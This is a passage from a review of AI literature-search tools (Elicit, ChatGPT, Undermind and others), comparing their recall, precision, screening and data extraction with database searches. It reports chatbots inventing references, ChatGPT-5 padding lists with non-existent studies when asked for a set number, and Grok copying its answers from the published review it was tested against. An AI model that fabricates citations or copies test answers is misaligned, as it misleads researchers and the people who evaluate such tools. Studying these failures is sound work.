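Two abstracts on papillary carcinoma and autopsies could have almost the same embedding, even if one reports a count of unsuspected cancers and the other describes patients who died of a known thyroid cancer. Only the first answers the question. The embedding model processed each abstract before anyone asked the question, so it could not give this difference extra weight.

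A reranker processes the question and one candidate paper together and scores how well they match. This helps it connect "undiagnosed" in the question with "unsuspected" in the abstract. The standard type is called a cross-encoder, but some systems use a general language model instead. A reranker has to run once for every candidate, which would take far too long for millions of papers, so systems use a faster method to find candidates and rerank only the top of the list.

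The size of that top part matters because the second stage can't move up a paper ranked below it. According to Tay, PubMed uses a machine-learned formula to reorder its first 500 results, while Primo Research Assistant, an AI tool in many library catalogues, uses embeddings to reorder only the first 30.

Tay thinks poor ranking is a bigger problem in library search than poor queries. Most users type a few sensible keywords, which retrieve the relevant papers but list them too far down for anyone to see. A model that adds synonyms can make this worse. If it expands "heart attack" with "chest pain" and "cardiac event", the search brings in papers on other conditions, and BM25 may rank a paper that matches several weak synonyms above one that matches the user's own words. This argument rests largely on Tay's informal testing, and it applies to people who read only the first page or two of results.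 The order matters much less to a systematic reviewer who screens every record.

### Following citations

Software can also do the snowballing that reviewers used to do by hand. It downloads a paper's reference list and the papers that cite it from a catalogue such as OpenAlex.

Rajit, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Automated citation searching in systematic review production*, simulated citation searching on 27 published systematic reviews in health, environmental management and social policy. They assumed that the reviewers knew none of the relevant studies at the start. They started from works that each review cited in its background or methods section, such as earlier reviews and definitions of a disease, and removed any that the review had also included as evidence. The program then collected every paper that cited a starting paper or was cited by one.

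The program's median recall was 35.8%, and it found more than 80% of the included studies for only three of the 27 reviews. Its median precision was 2.57%, compared with 0.83% for the reviews' own searches, so a reviewer would read about 39 records for each relevant one instead of 120.

The simulation was biased both against and for the program. Rajit and colleagues assumed that the original searches had found every relevant paper, so a relevant paper that only the program found would count as a mistake. They also tried many combinations of starting papers and reported the best one for each review, but real reviewers wouldn't know in advance which combination that was.

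The choice of starting paper may matter a lot. Consensus statements and frameworks tended to give the highest recall, although the differences between types of paper were not statistically significant. This is probably because most researchers in a field cite them. For the thyroid question, a widely used classification of thyroid tumours might lead to more autopsy studies than any single autopsy study. Rajit and colleagues recommend automated citation following as a supplement to a database search, and suggest that following citations for more than one step would find more papers.

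### Searching again after reading

A person who searches for "thyroid cancer autopsy" and finds an abstract about "occult microcarcinoma" will add that term and search again. Newer assistants do this too. LITERAS, one of the systems in the survey by Adamidi and colleagues, divides the work among four agents. One writes search terms, another runs them on PubMed, a third filters the results, and a fourth restarts the process if too few good papers remain. Evidence that such designs help is limited, because four of the search systems in that survey came with no formal test of whether they found the right papers.

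Clarke and Smucker (2026), in *Boolean queries are all you need?*, tested the loop on its own by giving GPT-5.5 a search engine that accepts only Boolean queries and uses no embeddings. At each turn, the model could run a new query and see a 200-word extract from the top result, ask for the next result of an earlier query, or open a full document. It graded each new document from 0 to 3 for relevance and used what it had read to write the next query. The loop stopped after 50 graded documents or 100 turns.

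Asked which social issues goth rock addressed, the model first searched for "goth rock" with words such as "political" and "issues". Another query replaced "society" with "darkness", "alienation" and "despair", and a third added "post-punk". None of these added terms was in the question. The model supplied them itself, whereas other systems use embeddings for this purpose.

On 86 questions, the agent scored an average of 0.69. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the most relevant documents are at the top of the first ten results. An embedding search that the same research group had entered in a 2024 competition scored 0.62, and the group's two BM25 searches scored 0.36 and 0.46. Its best entry, which combined 15 search methods with heavy reranking, scored 0.82 but needed 194 model calls per question, while the agent needed fewer than 74.

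The documents were web passages, not research papers, and the collection was public while GPT-5.5 was in training. The agent scored only 0.53 until another model graded the many documents the competition's judges had never assessed. Clarke and Smucker call the result exploratory. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit of newer search tools could come from reading and revising, and less from matching by meaning.

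An assistant that can always search again also needs a way to determine when to stop. Undermind runs successive searches and follows citations for eight to ten minutes, according to a product review by the medical librarian Dean Giustini (2025). As it runs out of relevant papers, each new batch contains fewer of them, and Undermind uses this decline to estimate how many remain. It might report that it has found 93% of the relevant papers after examining 144. The estimate can't include papers that are missing from Semantic Scholar, the database Undermind searches.

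### What the combination achieves

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, measured how much these techniques add when a system combines them. They took 250 computer science papers from June 2025 and tested whether software could find the works that each paper cites. Their system has four steps:

1. A language model reads the paper's abstract and writes ten keyword queries.
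2. A program sends these to arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.
3. It adds the papers in the results' reference lists, then the papers in those papers' reference lists, up to three steps away.
4. A ranking model sorts everything by how well it fits the original paper.

With the first two steps alone, recall levelled off at about 15%, even with some 100,000 results. With all four, it passed 80%.

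The 80% figure, however, requires a list of about 10,000 papers. Each paper in the test had about 37 references to find, so a list that long contains roughly one for every 340 papers. Few people would read that far. The first 100 results are a fairer picture of what a user would see:

| System | Recall, first 100 | Precision, first 100 | Recall, first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, ranked by embeddings | 22.2% | 8.0% | 51.9% |
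| Full system, ranked by a language model | 12.2% | 4.5% | 39.9% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 13.5% | 4.0% | 31.0% |
| PaSa | 7.4% | 4.5% | 27.8% |
| Keyword queries only, unranked | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The best version therefore put about eight of the 37 references in its first 100 results. That was more than ScholarQA and PaSa, two other research systems, did, but the comparison was uneven because Sahu and colleagues gave those two only the abstract of each paper, while their own ranking models used the full text. The search in the bottom row is also weaker than a real database search, because its results weren't sorted by relevance.

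The language model in the second row wrote arguments for and against citing each candidate before scoring it. This was slower and more expensive than ranking with embeddings, and it found far fewer of the cited papers, though it covered a wider range of topics.

The 80% is also in doubt because the system may have been able to look up the answers in each paper's own reference list, which would make the test meaningless. Sahu and colleagues say in the appendix that they removed citations and the bibliography from the text before the model wrote its queries. But the published algorithm has no step that removes the paper itself from the search results. All 250 papers are on arXiv, so a query based on a paper's abstract could easily find that same paper, and the third step would then download its complete reference list.

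The language model that ranks candidates has instructions to give any copy of the original paper a score of 0, which suggests that copies did turn up. A score of 0 would take the paper off the list but leave its references in. Sahu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the true recall could be well below 80%.

The results are also limited to computer science and to references on arXiv. Even a perfect score would mean only that the software had matched the authors' choices, a standard Sahu and colleagues found questionable.

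### The Erdős problems

A case from October 2025 shows this kind of search at its best. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found a paper about twenty years old that solved problem 339, which the site listed as open. The mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney then ran thousands of GPT-5 queries on other problems. Sellke reported that they had found published solutions to ten problems listed as open, and partial results on eleven more.

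Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, described this on X as GPT-5 solving ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

GPT-5's search was still useful. A paper can solve an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős, and can state it in the terms of another branch of mathematics, so a search for the problem's wording may never find the paper. Mathematicians could also check each find by reading the proof. But the episode can't be used to measure recall, because nobody knows how many other problems on the list had published solutions that GPT-5 missed.

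### Why the search is hard to repeat

A reviewer can publish a Boolean query for others to rerun, but can't do the same with a search that ranks papers by embeddings. The ranking depends on the embedding model, the index and the cut-off, and a company can change all three without telling its users. Tay adds that the number of hits in such a search is approximate or meaningless. Giustini considers the lack of a reproducible search strategy Undermind's main weakness, and one that most AI search tools share.

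Tools that write Boolean queries avoid only part of this problem. The user can save the query and run it again, but the tool may write a different one if asked the same question again. When Tay repeated questions, Web of Science Research Assistant and Primo Research Assistant changed their queries about one time in five, and Scopus AI did so nearly half the time.

Citation following is easier to report, since the result depends only on the starting papers, the database, the date and the number of steps. An agent like Clarke and Smucker's can log every query it ran so that other researchers can run them again, but the model may not choose the same queries if it starts over. Giustini recommends Undermind to health librarians for beginning a review and finding good starting papers. That leaves a conventional database for the search that others must be able to check.

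## What the assistants find and miss compared with database searches

Since 2023, researchers have compared AI assistants with database searches on the same questions. In most of these tests, the assistants found fewer than half of the relevant papers, but their lists were much shorter and a higher proportion of the papers on them were relevant. They also found some relevant papers that the database searches had missed. Because the assistants miss so many papers, they can't be the only search for a systematic review, but this matters much less to a doctor who wants ten good papers or a student who needs five.

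### Elicit and four published reviews

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) reports the most detailed of these tests. Between February 24 and March 11, 2025, Lau and Golder entered the questions from four recent health reviews into Elicit Pro, the top subscription version. Golder had led two of the reviews. One summarised earlier reviews on the harms of vaping in young people, and the other mapped studies of the cost-effectiveness of exercise programmes that British local authorities could fund. The other two were Cochrane reviews, one on the use of drugs that widen blood vessels in women having fertility treatment and one comparing implants with the patient's own tissue for breast reconstruction.

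For each question, Elicit picked the 500 best-matching papers in Semantic Scholar. It then scored each paper against criteria that Lau and Golder had edited to match the original review's, and kept the papers that scored high enough. When Elicit kept a paper that the original review had not included, Lau and Golder worked with the original reviewers to decide whether it met the criteria. The relevant papers in this test are those that the original review included plus those that passed this check.

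| Review | Relevant papers | Found by the original search | In Elicit's 500 | Left after Elicit's screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 56, among 381 records | 27 | 16, among 38 papers |
| Value of exercise programmes | 51 | 50, among 4,868 records | 24 | 13, among 30 papers |
| Drugs in fertility treatment | 52 | 48, among 347 records | 40 | 36, among 78 papers |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 41, among 6,308 records | 24 | 16, among 45 papers |

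Elicit's average recall was 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Lau and Golder consider 90% recall the minimum for a systematic review. Elicit's average precision was 41.8%, compared with 7.55% for the original searches.

Recall ranged by subject from about 26% for exercise programmes to 69% for fertility drugs. Lau and Golder suspect that drug reviews suit Elicit because they have clear-cut criteria, such as whether a patient received the drug. Public health reviews have vaguer criteria, and Elicit did worst on the two reviews of that kind.

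Elicit also found 11 relevant papers that the original searches had missed. At least six were outside the main databases those searches used. For example, the four extra fertility trials were in neither MEDLINE (the core of PubMed) nor Embase, another large medical database. The one extra paper on exercise programmes was in a database the reviewers had searched, but their filter for economic studies had removed it. Four additional trials could change a pooled estimate, so even a team that has searched databases thoroughly has reason to run Elicit too.

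### What the search missed and what the screening removed

The breast reconstruction review shows where Elicit lost papers:

1. There were 45 relevant papers. Elicit's 500 contained 24 of them, so the search had already missed 21.
2. Elicit's screening cut the 500 papers to 45. It kept 16 of the 24 relevant papers and removed eight.
3. The final recall was therefore 16 ÷ 45, or 35.6%.

All 21 papers that the search missed were in Semantic Scholar, so Elicit could have found them. Across all four reviews, the search missed 91 of 206 relevant papers. Of those 91, 76 were in Semantic Scholar. Screening removed another 34 relevant papers. Most of the loss therefore came from how Elicit chose its 500 papers, rather than from gaps in the database or from screening. Even with perfect screening, average recall would have been only about 56%.

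Researchers can recover some of these papers by exporting Elicit's full list of 500 and screening it themselves. This is worth considering because Elicit's own screening was inconsistent. It kept nine pre-2015 papers on exercise programmes, although the criteria excluded them. It treated two copies of one paper as separate studies, scored them 4.1 and 4.8, and kept only the higher-scoring one. In the breast reconstruction review, it rejected a paper that met every criterion because the paper scored 4.8 and the cut-off was "greater than 4.8", but it kept other papers with the same score.

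### How fair the comparison is

The precision figures overstate Elicit's advantage. Lau and Golder calculated precision for the original searches from all the records that people then had to screen, but for Elicit from only the records left after its own screening.

In the breast reconstruction review, the original search had a precision of 0.65% (41 of 6,308), so the reviewers read 154 records for each relevant one. Elicit's final list had a precision of 35.6% (16 of 45), or fewer than three papers for each relevant one. Before screening, Elicit's precision was only 4.8% (24 of 500), or about 21 papers for each relevant one. That is a sevenfold improvement on the original search, compared with the fiftyfold improvement that the published figures suggest.

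In two of the four reviews, Elicit's advantage disappears at this stage because the database search returned fewer records to read and more relevant papers. The vaping search returned 381 records, of which 56 were relevant, while Elicit's 500 included 27 relevant papers. The fertility search returned 347 records, of which 48 were relevant, while Elicit's 500 included 40. Elicit's short final lists save work only for reviewers willing to rely on its screening.

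The recall figures favour the original searches because the list of relevant papers consists mostly of what those searches found. In the breast reconstruction review, 41 of the 45 came from the original search. Papers that both the original search and Elicit missed aren't on the list, so they don't lower either recall figure. If ten such papers existed, the original search's recall would fall from 91% to 75%, and Elicit's from 36% to 29%. The original search would still have found about two and a half times as many papers as Elicit, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than either percentage.

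*A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* calls such a figure "relative recall" because it depends on a list of known papers chosen beforehand. Database searches can also miss a lot. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies* reports that a conventional MEDLINE search for one review had a recall of only 58%. A search built with a tool that counts word frequencies reached 84% for that review, although the tool usually did worse than the conventional search.

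Elicit could also have benefited slightly from being run later. For example, Lau and Golder ran it three months after the original vaping search and could not always correct for papers published in between.

The included studies of a systematic review are still a better standard than the reference list of an ordinary paper, which other tests use. Sahu and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant each cited work was to the paper that cited it. It rated 51% of the papers' own references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the works in equally long lists from the team's two best ranking methods. The model saw only titles and abstracts, so it may have underrated works cited for a detail in the full text. Authors also cite software, famous background papers and work by people they know. About 5% of the papers' references were to work by the citing authors or their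 co-authors, compared with about 2% for the ranking methods. A test based on reference lists penalizes a search tool for leaving out a standard software citation, even though the tool hasn't missed any evidence. Systematic reviews avoid most of this problem because they select studies by written criteria.

### Whether Elicit has improved

In *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review*, Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues (2025) tested Elicit against a single review of reviews in April 2023. By Lau and Golder's count, Elicit found 3 of the 17 included studies (18%) and three others that met the criteria. In Lau and Golder's own later test, Elicit's recall, calculated the same way, was between 24% and 67%.

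Elicit may well have improved over those two years, but these figures are weak evidence of it, because the gap between the easiest and hardest of Lau and Golder's four subjects is much larger than the gap between their hardest subject and the 2023 result. A fair test would be to run the same questions through Elicit again.

Lau and Golder recommend using Elicit before or after the main search. A team applying for a grant can use it to estimate how much literature exists, or to check that a planned review will have studies to include. It can also supply known relevant papers for testing a database query, and look for papers the main search missed.

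*Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Adults with Type 2 Diabetes*, a rapid review, used Elicit's review workflow to find and organise papers. The reviewers interpreted and combined the findings themselves instead of using Elicit's automatic report. This protects readers from errors in an AI summary, but the review could still omit relevant papers that the search missed.

### Deep research tools

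Deep research modes run many searches, so one might expect them to miss less. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025) tested this on May 6, 2025, with a review of artificial intelligence in dental implant treatment. Two reviewers searched PubMed for papers published since 2020 and selected those that met the criteria. ChatGPT's deep research mode was told to search PubMed too, using the same search terms and similar criteria.

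The reviewers found 124 records and included 23 papers. According to its output, ChatGPT found 114 records and 13 eligible papers. Eleven of those papers were among the reviewers' 23, and the other two did not exist. ChatGPT's recall was 47.8% (11 of 23). It took 19 minutes, while the two reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

Unlike Elicit, ChatGPT added no relevant papers to those the reviewers had selected. It was supposed to search the same database as the reviewers, so it had no wider coverage. The test also used the reviewers' selection as its standard, so ChatGPT could at best match them.

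Older tests found much lower recall. According to Bencze and colleagues, the systematic review *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* found that AI searches missed between 68% and 96% of the relevant studies, with a median of 91%. The review covered research up to January 2025, the month before OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT. Finding nearly half of the papers looks like progress, although the tests covered different subjects.

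*Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (Parkington, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, less encouraging test. In October 2025, the team used three modes of GPT-5 (default, agent and deep research) to prepare a review of virtual reality exercise games as a treatment for depression. In an early task, finding existing reviews on the subject, each mode found two of the eight relevant reviews that people had found in PubMed. None of the modes invented a review. Only the agent mode found the team's own entry in PROSPERO, the register of planned systematic reviews, and it also returned several irrelevant entries.

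Tay argues in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* that academic deep research tools are most useful for getting to know a field quickly, before reading the papers. Two good reviews may be enough for that. But a team checking whether someone has already answered its question can't rely on a tool that misses six reviews out of eight, because the team could spend a year repeating one of the six.

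Parkington and colleagues had people, not GPT-5, run the main search of MEDLINE, Embase and PsycINFO (the main psychology database), because ChatGPT could not reliably reach subscription databases or run a query that others could repeat. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, published in October 2026, reviewed other studies and similarly concluded that language models can write the query but don't yet run the search reliably enough on their own for a systematic review.

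Both deep research tests were small, with 23 relevant papers in one and eight in the other, and both used models from 2025.

### When experts judge the first ten results

A clinician with a question about a patient usually wants a few important papers, and ChatGPT does much better at finding these. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite (an assistant built on a citation database) and PubMed between August 2025 and January 2026. The study used the free versions, and ChatGPT-5 could search the web.

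The four questions concerned cardiac resynchronisation therapy, in which a pacemaker makes the heart's two main pumping chambers contract together. Two were on established topics and two on emerging ones. Di Febo and colleagues gave the AI tools each question in four wordings and ran three PubMed queries of increasing complexity. They took up to ten results from each search and added the studies included in a good systematic review on each topic. Three specialists then rated every paper from 0 to 3 without knowing which tool had found it. A paper counted as relevant if its average rating was above 2.5.

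In a typical ChatGPT-5 search, 90% of the papers were relevant, about 32 percentage points more than in a PubMed search after adjusting for the topic. Scite had the lowest share of relevant papers, at 20%. ChatGPT-5 also returned more of the papers the specialists had picked as most important. PubMed did best on one question, a specific one on an established topic, where 90% of its results were relevant.

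Neither the wording of the question nor the complexity of the PubMed query made a significant difference. The PubMed result may surprise librarians, but the test counted only the first ten papers, so it would have missed any relevant papers that a better Boolean query added much further down the list.

Di Febo and colleagues also measured how many of the studies in the four systematic reviews ChatGPT-5 could find. On each topic, they asked it for as many studies as the review had included, limited to the same study types and period. It found 25 of the 59 clinical studies, or 42%.

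The specialists rated only 18 of the 34 missing studies as relevant, but seven of the 34 were among the most important papers on their topic. ChatGPT-5 listed 34 other studies in their place, ten of which did not exist. The specialists judged 12 of these replacements relevant and seven important, which suggests that the reviews had also missed relevant studies.

ChatGPT-5 invented no references when asked for ten papers. When asked for more, it invented ten, all after the eleventh reference in a list. Nine of these were on a broad, emerging topic for which it had to list 22 studies. Asking for a fixed number of papers can lead the model to list more than it has found.

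The same model beat PubMed on the first ten results but missed more than half of the studies in published reviews. The first result is what matters to a doctor preparing a talk on pacemakers, but missing seven key studies would be a serious problem for a guideline panel. Di Febo and colleagues caution that all four questions came from one small area of cardiology, and that most of the papers the specialists rated came from the tools themselves.

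### Chatbots and PubMed for a handful of papers

*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports a test that 13 librarians from ten Massachusetts institutions ran in August and September 2024. They wanted to know what an untrained searcher would get from six chatbots, mostly in their free versions. One request was for articles on using Teach-Back at hospital discharge, a method in which patients repeat their instructions in their own words. The other was for articles on whether low-bacteria diets affect blood infections or length of hospital stay. Four to eight librarians tried each chatbot, asking up to three more times for additional articles. They compared the results with one simple PubMed search per topic.

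| Tool | Invented references | Number needed to read | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0% | 1.0 | 87 |
| Perplexity | 6.5% | 1.1 | 63 |
| Claude | 40% | 1.8 | 50 |
| PubMed | 0% | 3.3 | 100 |
| Gemini | 72% | 3.7 | 24 |
| Copilot | 73% | 4.7 | 32 |
| ChatGPT | 81% | 6.2 | 21 |

The number needed to read includes invented references, which is why ChatGPT's is so high even though most of its real papers were relevant. PubMed is in the middle because 93 of its 134 results were irrelevant. An invented reference usually takes the user more time than an irrelevant one. Users can often rule out an irrelevant paper by its title, but the librarians had to search PubMed, the journal and the web before they could call a reference invented.

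Three chatbots did better than PubMed on the number needed to read, which is how many papers a reader must check to find one relevant paper, but getting a similar number of papers from them took far more requests. Perplexity produced 42 relevant papers from 44 requests, while PubMed produced 41 from two searches. Each chatbot response contained about five references on average, some of them repeats. Of PubMed's 41 relevant papers, 31 appeared in no chatbot's results. Claude found 21 relevant papers that no other tool found, the most of any chatbot.

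The chatbots also gave about the same number of references whatever the topic. PubMed returned 36 records on Teach-Back and 98 on the diets, so the searcher could see roughly how much had been published on each. The librarians worry that people who rely on chatbots will get a "flattened" view of research, in which every subject seems to have about five papers. Most of these chatbots now have newer versions, and the rates of invented references in particular describe 2024. Even if every reference is real, the short lists are a problem for anyone who needs to know the extent of a field.

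The best source also depends on the question. Yip, Sun and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT between November 2023 and early 2024 (*Artificial intelligence's contribution to biomedical literature search*, 2025). When they asked for studies on genetic risk factors for long COVID, GPT-4 with web search returned mostly news articles. With Scholarly, an add-on that searched academic papers, ChatGPT returned three or four relevant studies each time. When they asked how long patients on the diabetes drug Ozempic should fast before surgery, Scholarly found nothing relevant in five attempts. GPT-4 with web search found the professional guidelines but mentioned in only two of five answers that the evidence behind them was limited.

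In autumn 2024, Canada's Drug Agency compared three tools with its usual searches: Microsoft Copilot, the scholarly index Lens.org, and SpiderCite, which follows citations. Featherstone (2026) reports in *Evaluating automated or artificial intelligence search tools for evidence synthesis* that the tools' performance varied from task to task. The agency's librarians therefore now use such tools only for the tasks or types of project that the tools suit.

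### Asking the same question again

The consistency score in the Massachusetts test is the percent chance that a given librarian saw a given real paper that a tool produced. PubMed scored 100 and ChatGPT 21. With six people in a session, the lowest possible score is about 17, which means no two people saw any of the same papers. Two students who gave ChatGPT the same assignment question could therefore have read almost entirely different literature.

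Yip and colleagues measured the same problem by asking ChatGPT ten times, in a new session each time, for six studies of proteins in the gel of the eye in people with macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. A thorough conventional search had found ten such papers. GPT-4 with web search found no relevant studies in five of the ten attempts. In its best attempt, all six references were accurate and five were relevant, including one that the researchers had missed.

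Google's first ten results for the same topic included six relevant papers, and Google Scholar's included four. PubMed returned six papers, one of them relevant. Yip and colleagues searched with a plain phrase, without the synonyms and operators a trained searcher would use, so this result is weak evidence of what PubMed can do.

Connecting the model to a database of papers made the results more consistent. With Scholarly, ChatGPT gave accurate references in all ten attempts, but it kept returning the same four of the ten known relevant papers. A user might easily have concluded that there were no others. Over ten attempts, Consensus's version of ChatGPT found three relevant papers that no other method found.

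For a background section, getting different results on different days is mostly a nuisance, and asking several times may turn up more papers. A systematic review team, however, has to publish a search that others can check. Lau and Golder object that in early 2025 Elicit did not show the query it used to choose its 500 papers. Elicit announced in 2026 that its review workflow had become reproducible and auditable at every step, and it now exports its search strategies with the finished report. Outsiders can therefore see what the tool searched for, but the announcement is not a test of whether a second run returns the same papers.

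*Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* found that published database searches often fall short of this standard too. Some tests of the assistants have a related weakness. For example, ChatGPT-5 found 25 of the 59 studies in the test by Di Febo and colleagues, but they ran each prompt only once, so it might have found more or fewer on another attempt.

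## Screening papers and extracting their data

A thorough search returns mostly irrelevant records, and someone has to sort them. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models* (2025), Sollini, Pini and colleagues describe a typical case, their own systematic review of a radioactive drug for advanced prostate cancer. Their search returned 4,362 records, of which they assessed 24 in detail and included 18.

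### How people screen and extract

In a systematic review, two people usually read every title and abstract independently, and each votes to keep or exclude the paper. They settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person. They then get the full text of every remaining paper and vote again. The second reader is there to catch what the first overlooks. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that a person screening abstracts alone will wrongly exclude a relevant study at about 13%.

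To extract data, reviewers design a form with a column for each fact they need, such as the number of participants or the dose, and fill in one row per paper. In *SciDaSynth*, Wang, Huey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 researchers about this work. Nine used Excel. One said that numbers and their units are sometimes in different parts of a paper. Another often forgot where a figure had come from and had to start again.

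People also make mistakes when extracting data. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, though most are minor, such as rounding errors.

### How a language model does the same work

Older screening programs had to learn from the reviewers' own decisions, but a language model can start from written criteria alone:

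1. The reviewers write their criteria, for example "participants are nurses" and "the study measured blood pressure".
2. The software puts the criteria and one abstract into a prompt and asks the model for a judgement.
3. The model returns a verdict or a score, often with a reason. Elicit also gives a supporting quotation from the paper.
4. If the model gives scores, the reviewers choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off loses fewer relevant papers but leaves more irrelevant ones to read.
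5. The model judges the full text of the remaining papers in the same way.
6. The reviewers name the columns of the data table, and the model fills in a row for each paper, ideally with a quotation behind each entry.

Screening results depend heavily on how the criteria are worded. If 60% of the participants in a study are nurses and the rest are porters, two human reviewers will probably notice that the criteria don't cover this case and agree on a rule. A model may apply its own interpretation to thousands of abstracts without flagging the ambiguity. *PARIS* (2026) describes an earlier test in which 18 models reduced one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93% across three reviews, and the results depended strongly on the wording of the criteria. Elicit examined the relevant papers that its tool had wrongly excluded and traced half of the errors to poor criteria, which the tool itself had generated.

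### What 97% recall means for 5,000 abstracts

A screener's specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it correctly rejects. Elicit reports 97% recall and 93% specificity for its screening of abstracts. Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 50 are relevant:

- Relevant papers kept: 0.97 × 50 = 48.5, so the screener loses one or two.
- Irrelevant papers rejected: 0.93 × 4,950 ≈ 4,603, which leaves about 347.
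- Total kept: about 395, of which 12% are relevant.

The reviewers no longer have to read roughly 4,600 of the 5,000 abstracts, but seven out of eight papers that the screener keeps are irrelevant. Irrelevant papers outnumber relevant ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly keeping even 7% of them produces many false alarms. If half of the abstracts were relevant, 93% of the papers kept by the same screener would be relevant.

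*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025) found this effect in practice. The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced set of 800 records, the highest precision was 92.7%. On 119,695 records from repeated database searches, the best combinations of model and prompt had recall of 75.6% to 100% but precision of only 0.4% to 9.6%, so a reviewer would read 10 to 250 records for each relevant one.

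### How far to trust the company's figures

Elicit's figures come from the company's own tests. Its first evaluation, in 2025, reported 93.6% recall and 62.8% specificity. At that specificity, the screener in the example would keep about 1,840 irrelevant papers instead of 347. The relevant papers in the test were studies included in 58 published reviews. To find irrelevant ones, Elicit ran the reviews' questions through Consensus and removed any result that a language model rated too relevant. This avoided counting relevant papers as irrelevant, but it probably also removed many of the borderline papers that are hardest to judge.

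An independent test from the same period had a much lower result. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit's screening kept only 81 of the 115 relevant papers its search had found, or 70%. The test covered only four reviews, and the newer version may do better.

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) tested other models on five reviews with between 485 and 3,966 records each, and results again varied considerably from one review to the next. At the abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review and removed between 62% and 97% of the records. Qwen 2.5 removed more, up to 99%, but its recall was only 77% to 89%. These are older models, and the researchers had refined the prompts to favour recall.

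### Elicit and 20 nursing trials

Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, tested extraction separately. They chose 20 randomised trials from FIT-Nursing Care, a Swiss platform where one trained reviewer summarises each study and a second checks the summary. In August and September 2024, they uploaded the trial PDFs to Elicit and had it extract seven items from each. One researcher compared Elicit's 140 entries with the human summaries, and another checked the comparison.

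| Item | Elicit gave more | Equal | Elicit left out something important | Different or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study objectives | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Sample characteristics | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Number of participants | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Study design | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention | 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Outcome measured | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Effects of the intervention | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

Half of Elicit's entries were at least as complete as the human ones. Another 64 (45.7%) lacked something important, and six (4.3%) were different or wrong. Elicit did worst on the effects of the intervention, which reviewers need for a pooled estimate. For these, 19 of 20 entries were incomplete.

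The company's own accuracy figures look much better, partly because they measure something different. Elicit had a language model compare its extractions with 128 vetted answers and reported 94% accuracy. This is close to its 95.7% accuracy in the nursing test when omissions aren't counted as errors. The 94% figure is less precise than it looks, because the company had previously found its automatic judge agreed with human checkers only 89% of the time. The company also cites VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm that found nine errors in 1,511 entries.

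Bianchi and colleagues warn that an incomplete entry isn't necessarily a bad one. The platform's reviewers were writing summaries for nurses and may have chosen different details, and extra information from Elicit wasn't always useful. At the time, Elicit also couldn't read figures such as flowcharts. It has since added extraction from tables.

### Six chatbots attempt a whole review

Sollini and colleagues gave general chatbots all the main tasks of their prostate cancer review. They tested five in February 2025 and six in April, using simple prompts that a team without special training might write. For the first task, each chatbot had to search PubMed and select papers using the original criteria. For the second, it received the 18 included papers and had to fill in a table with 11 entries per paper, 198 in all. The second task didn't depend on the first, so a chatbot that searched badly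 could still extract well.

| Chatbot, April 2025 | Relevant papers found, of 18 | Correct table entries, of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 180 (91%) |
| ChatGPT o4-mini-high | 9 | 99 (50%) |
| Grok 3 | 8 | Could not be tested fairly |
| Mistral Le Chat | 3 | 157 (79%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 185 (93%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No access to PubMed | 162 (82%) |

DeepSeek R1 found the fewest papers of the five chatbots that could search, but it produced the most accurate table. None of its entries was completely wrong, though 13 were partly wrong or incomplete. Even so, it got every entry right for only seven of the 18 papers. When a table has many columns, even a low error rate per entry leaves most rows needing correction.

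Searching improved quickly. In February, an earlier Gemini model found none of the 18 papers and invented 30. In April, Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode found 13 and invented none. Extraction didn't improve as steadily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 183 entries right in February but 162 in April, although the researchers list the same version both times. The result of a single test can therefore differ noticeably from a tool's usual accuracy.

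The researchers couldn't score Grok's table because Grok found their published review online and copied the table from it. Other chatbots with web access could also have used the review to find the 18 papers, so Gemini's total of 13 may overstate how well it would have done without the review.

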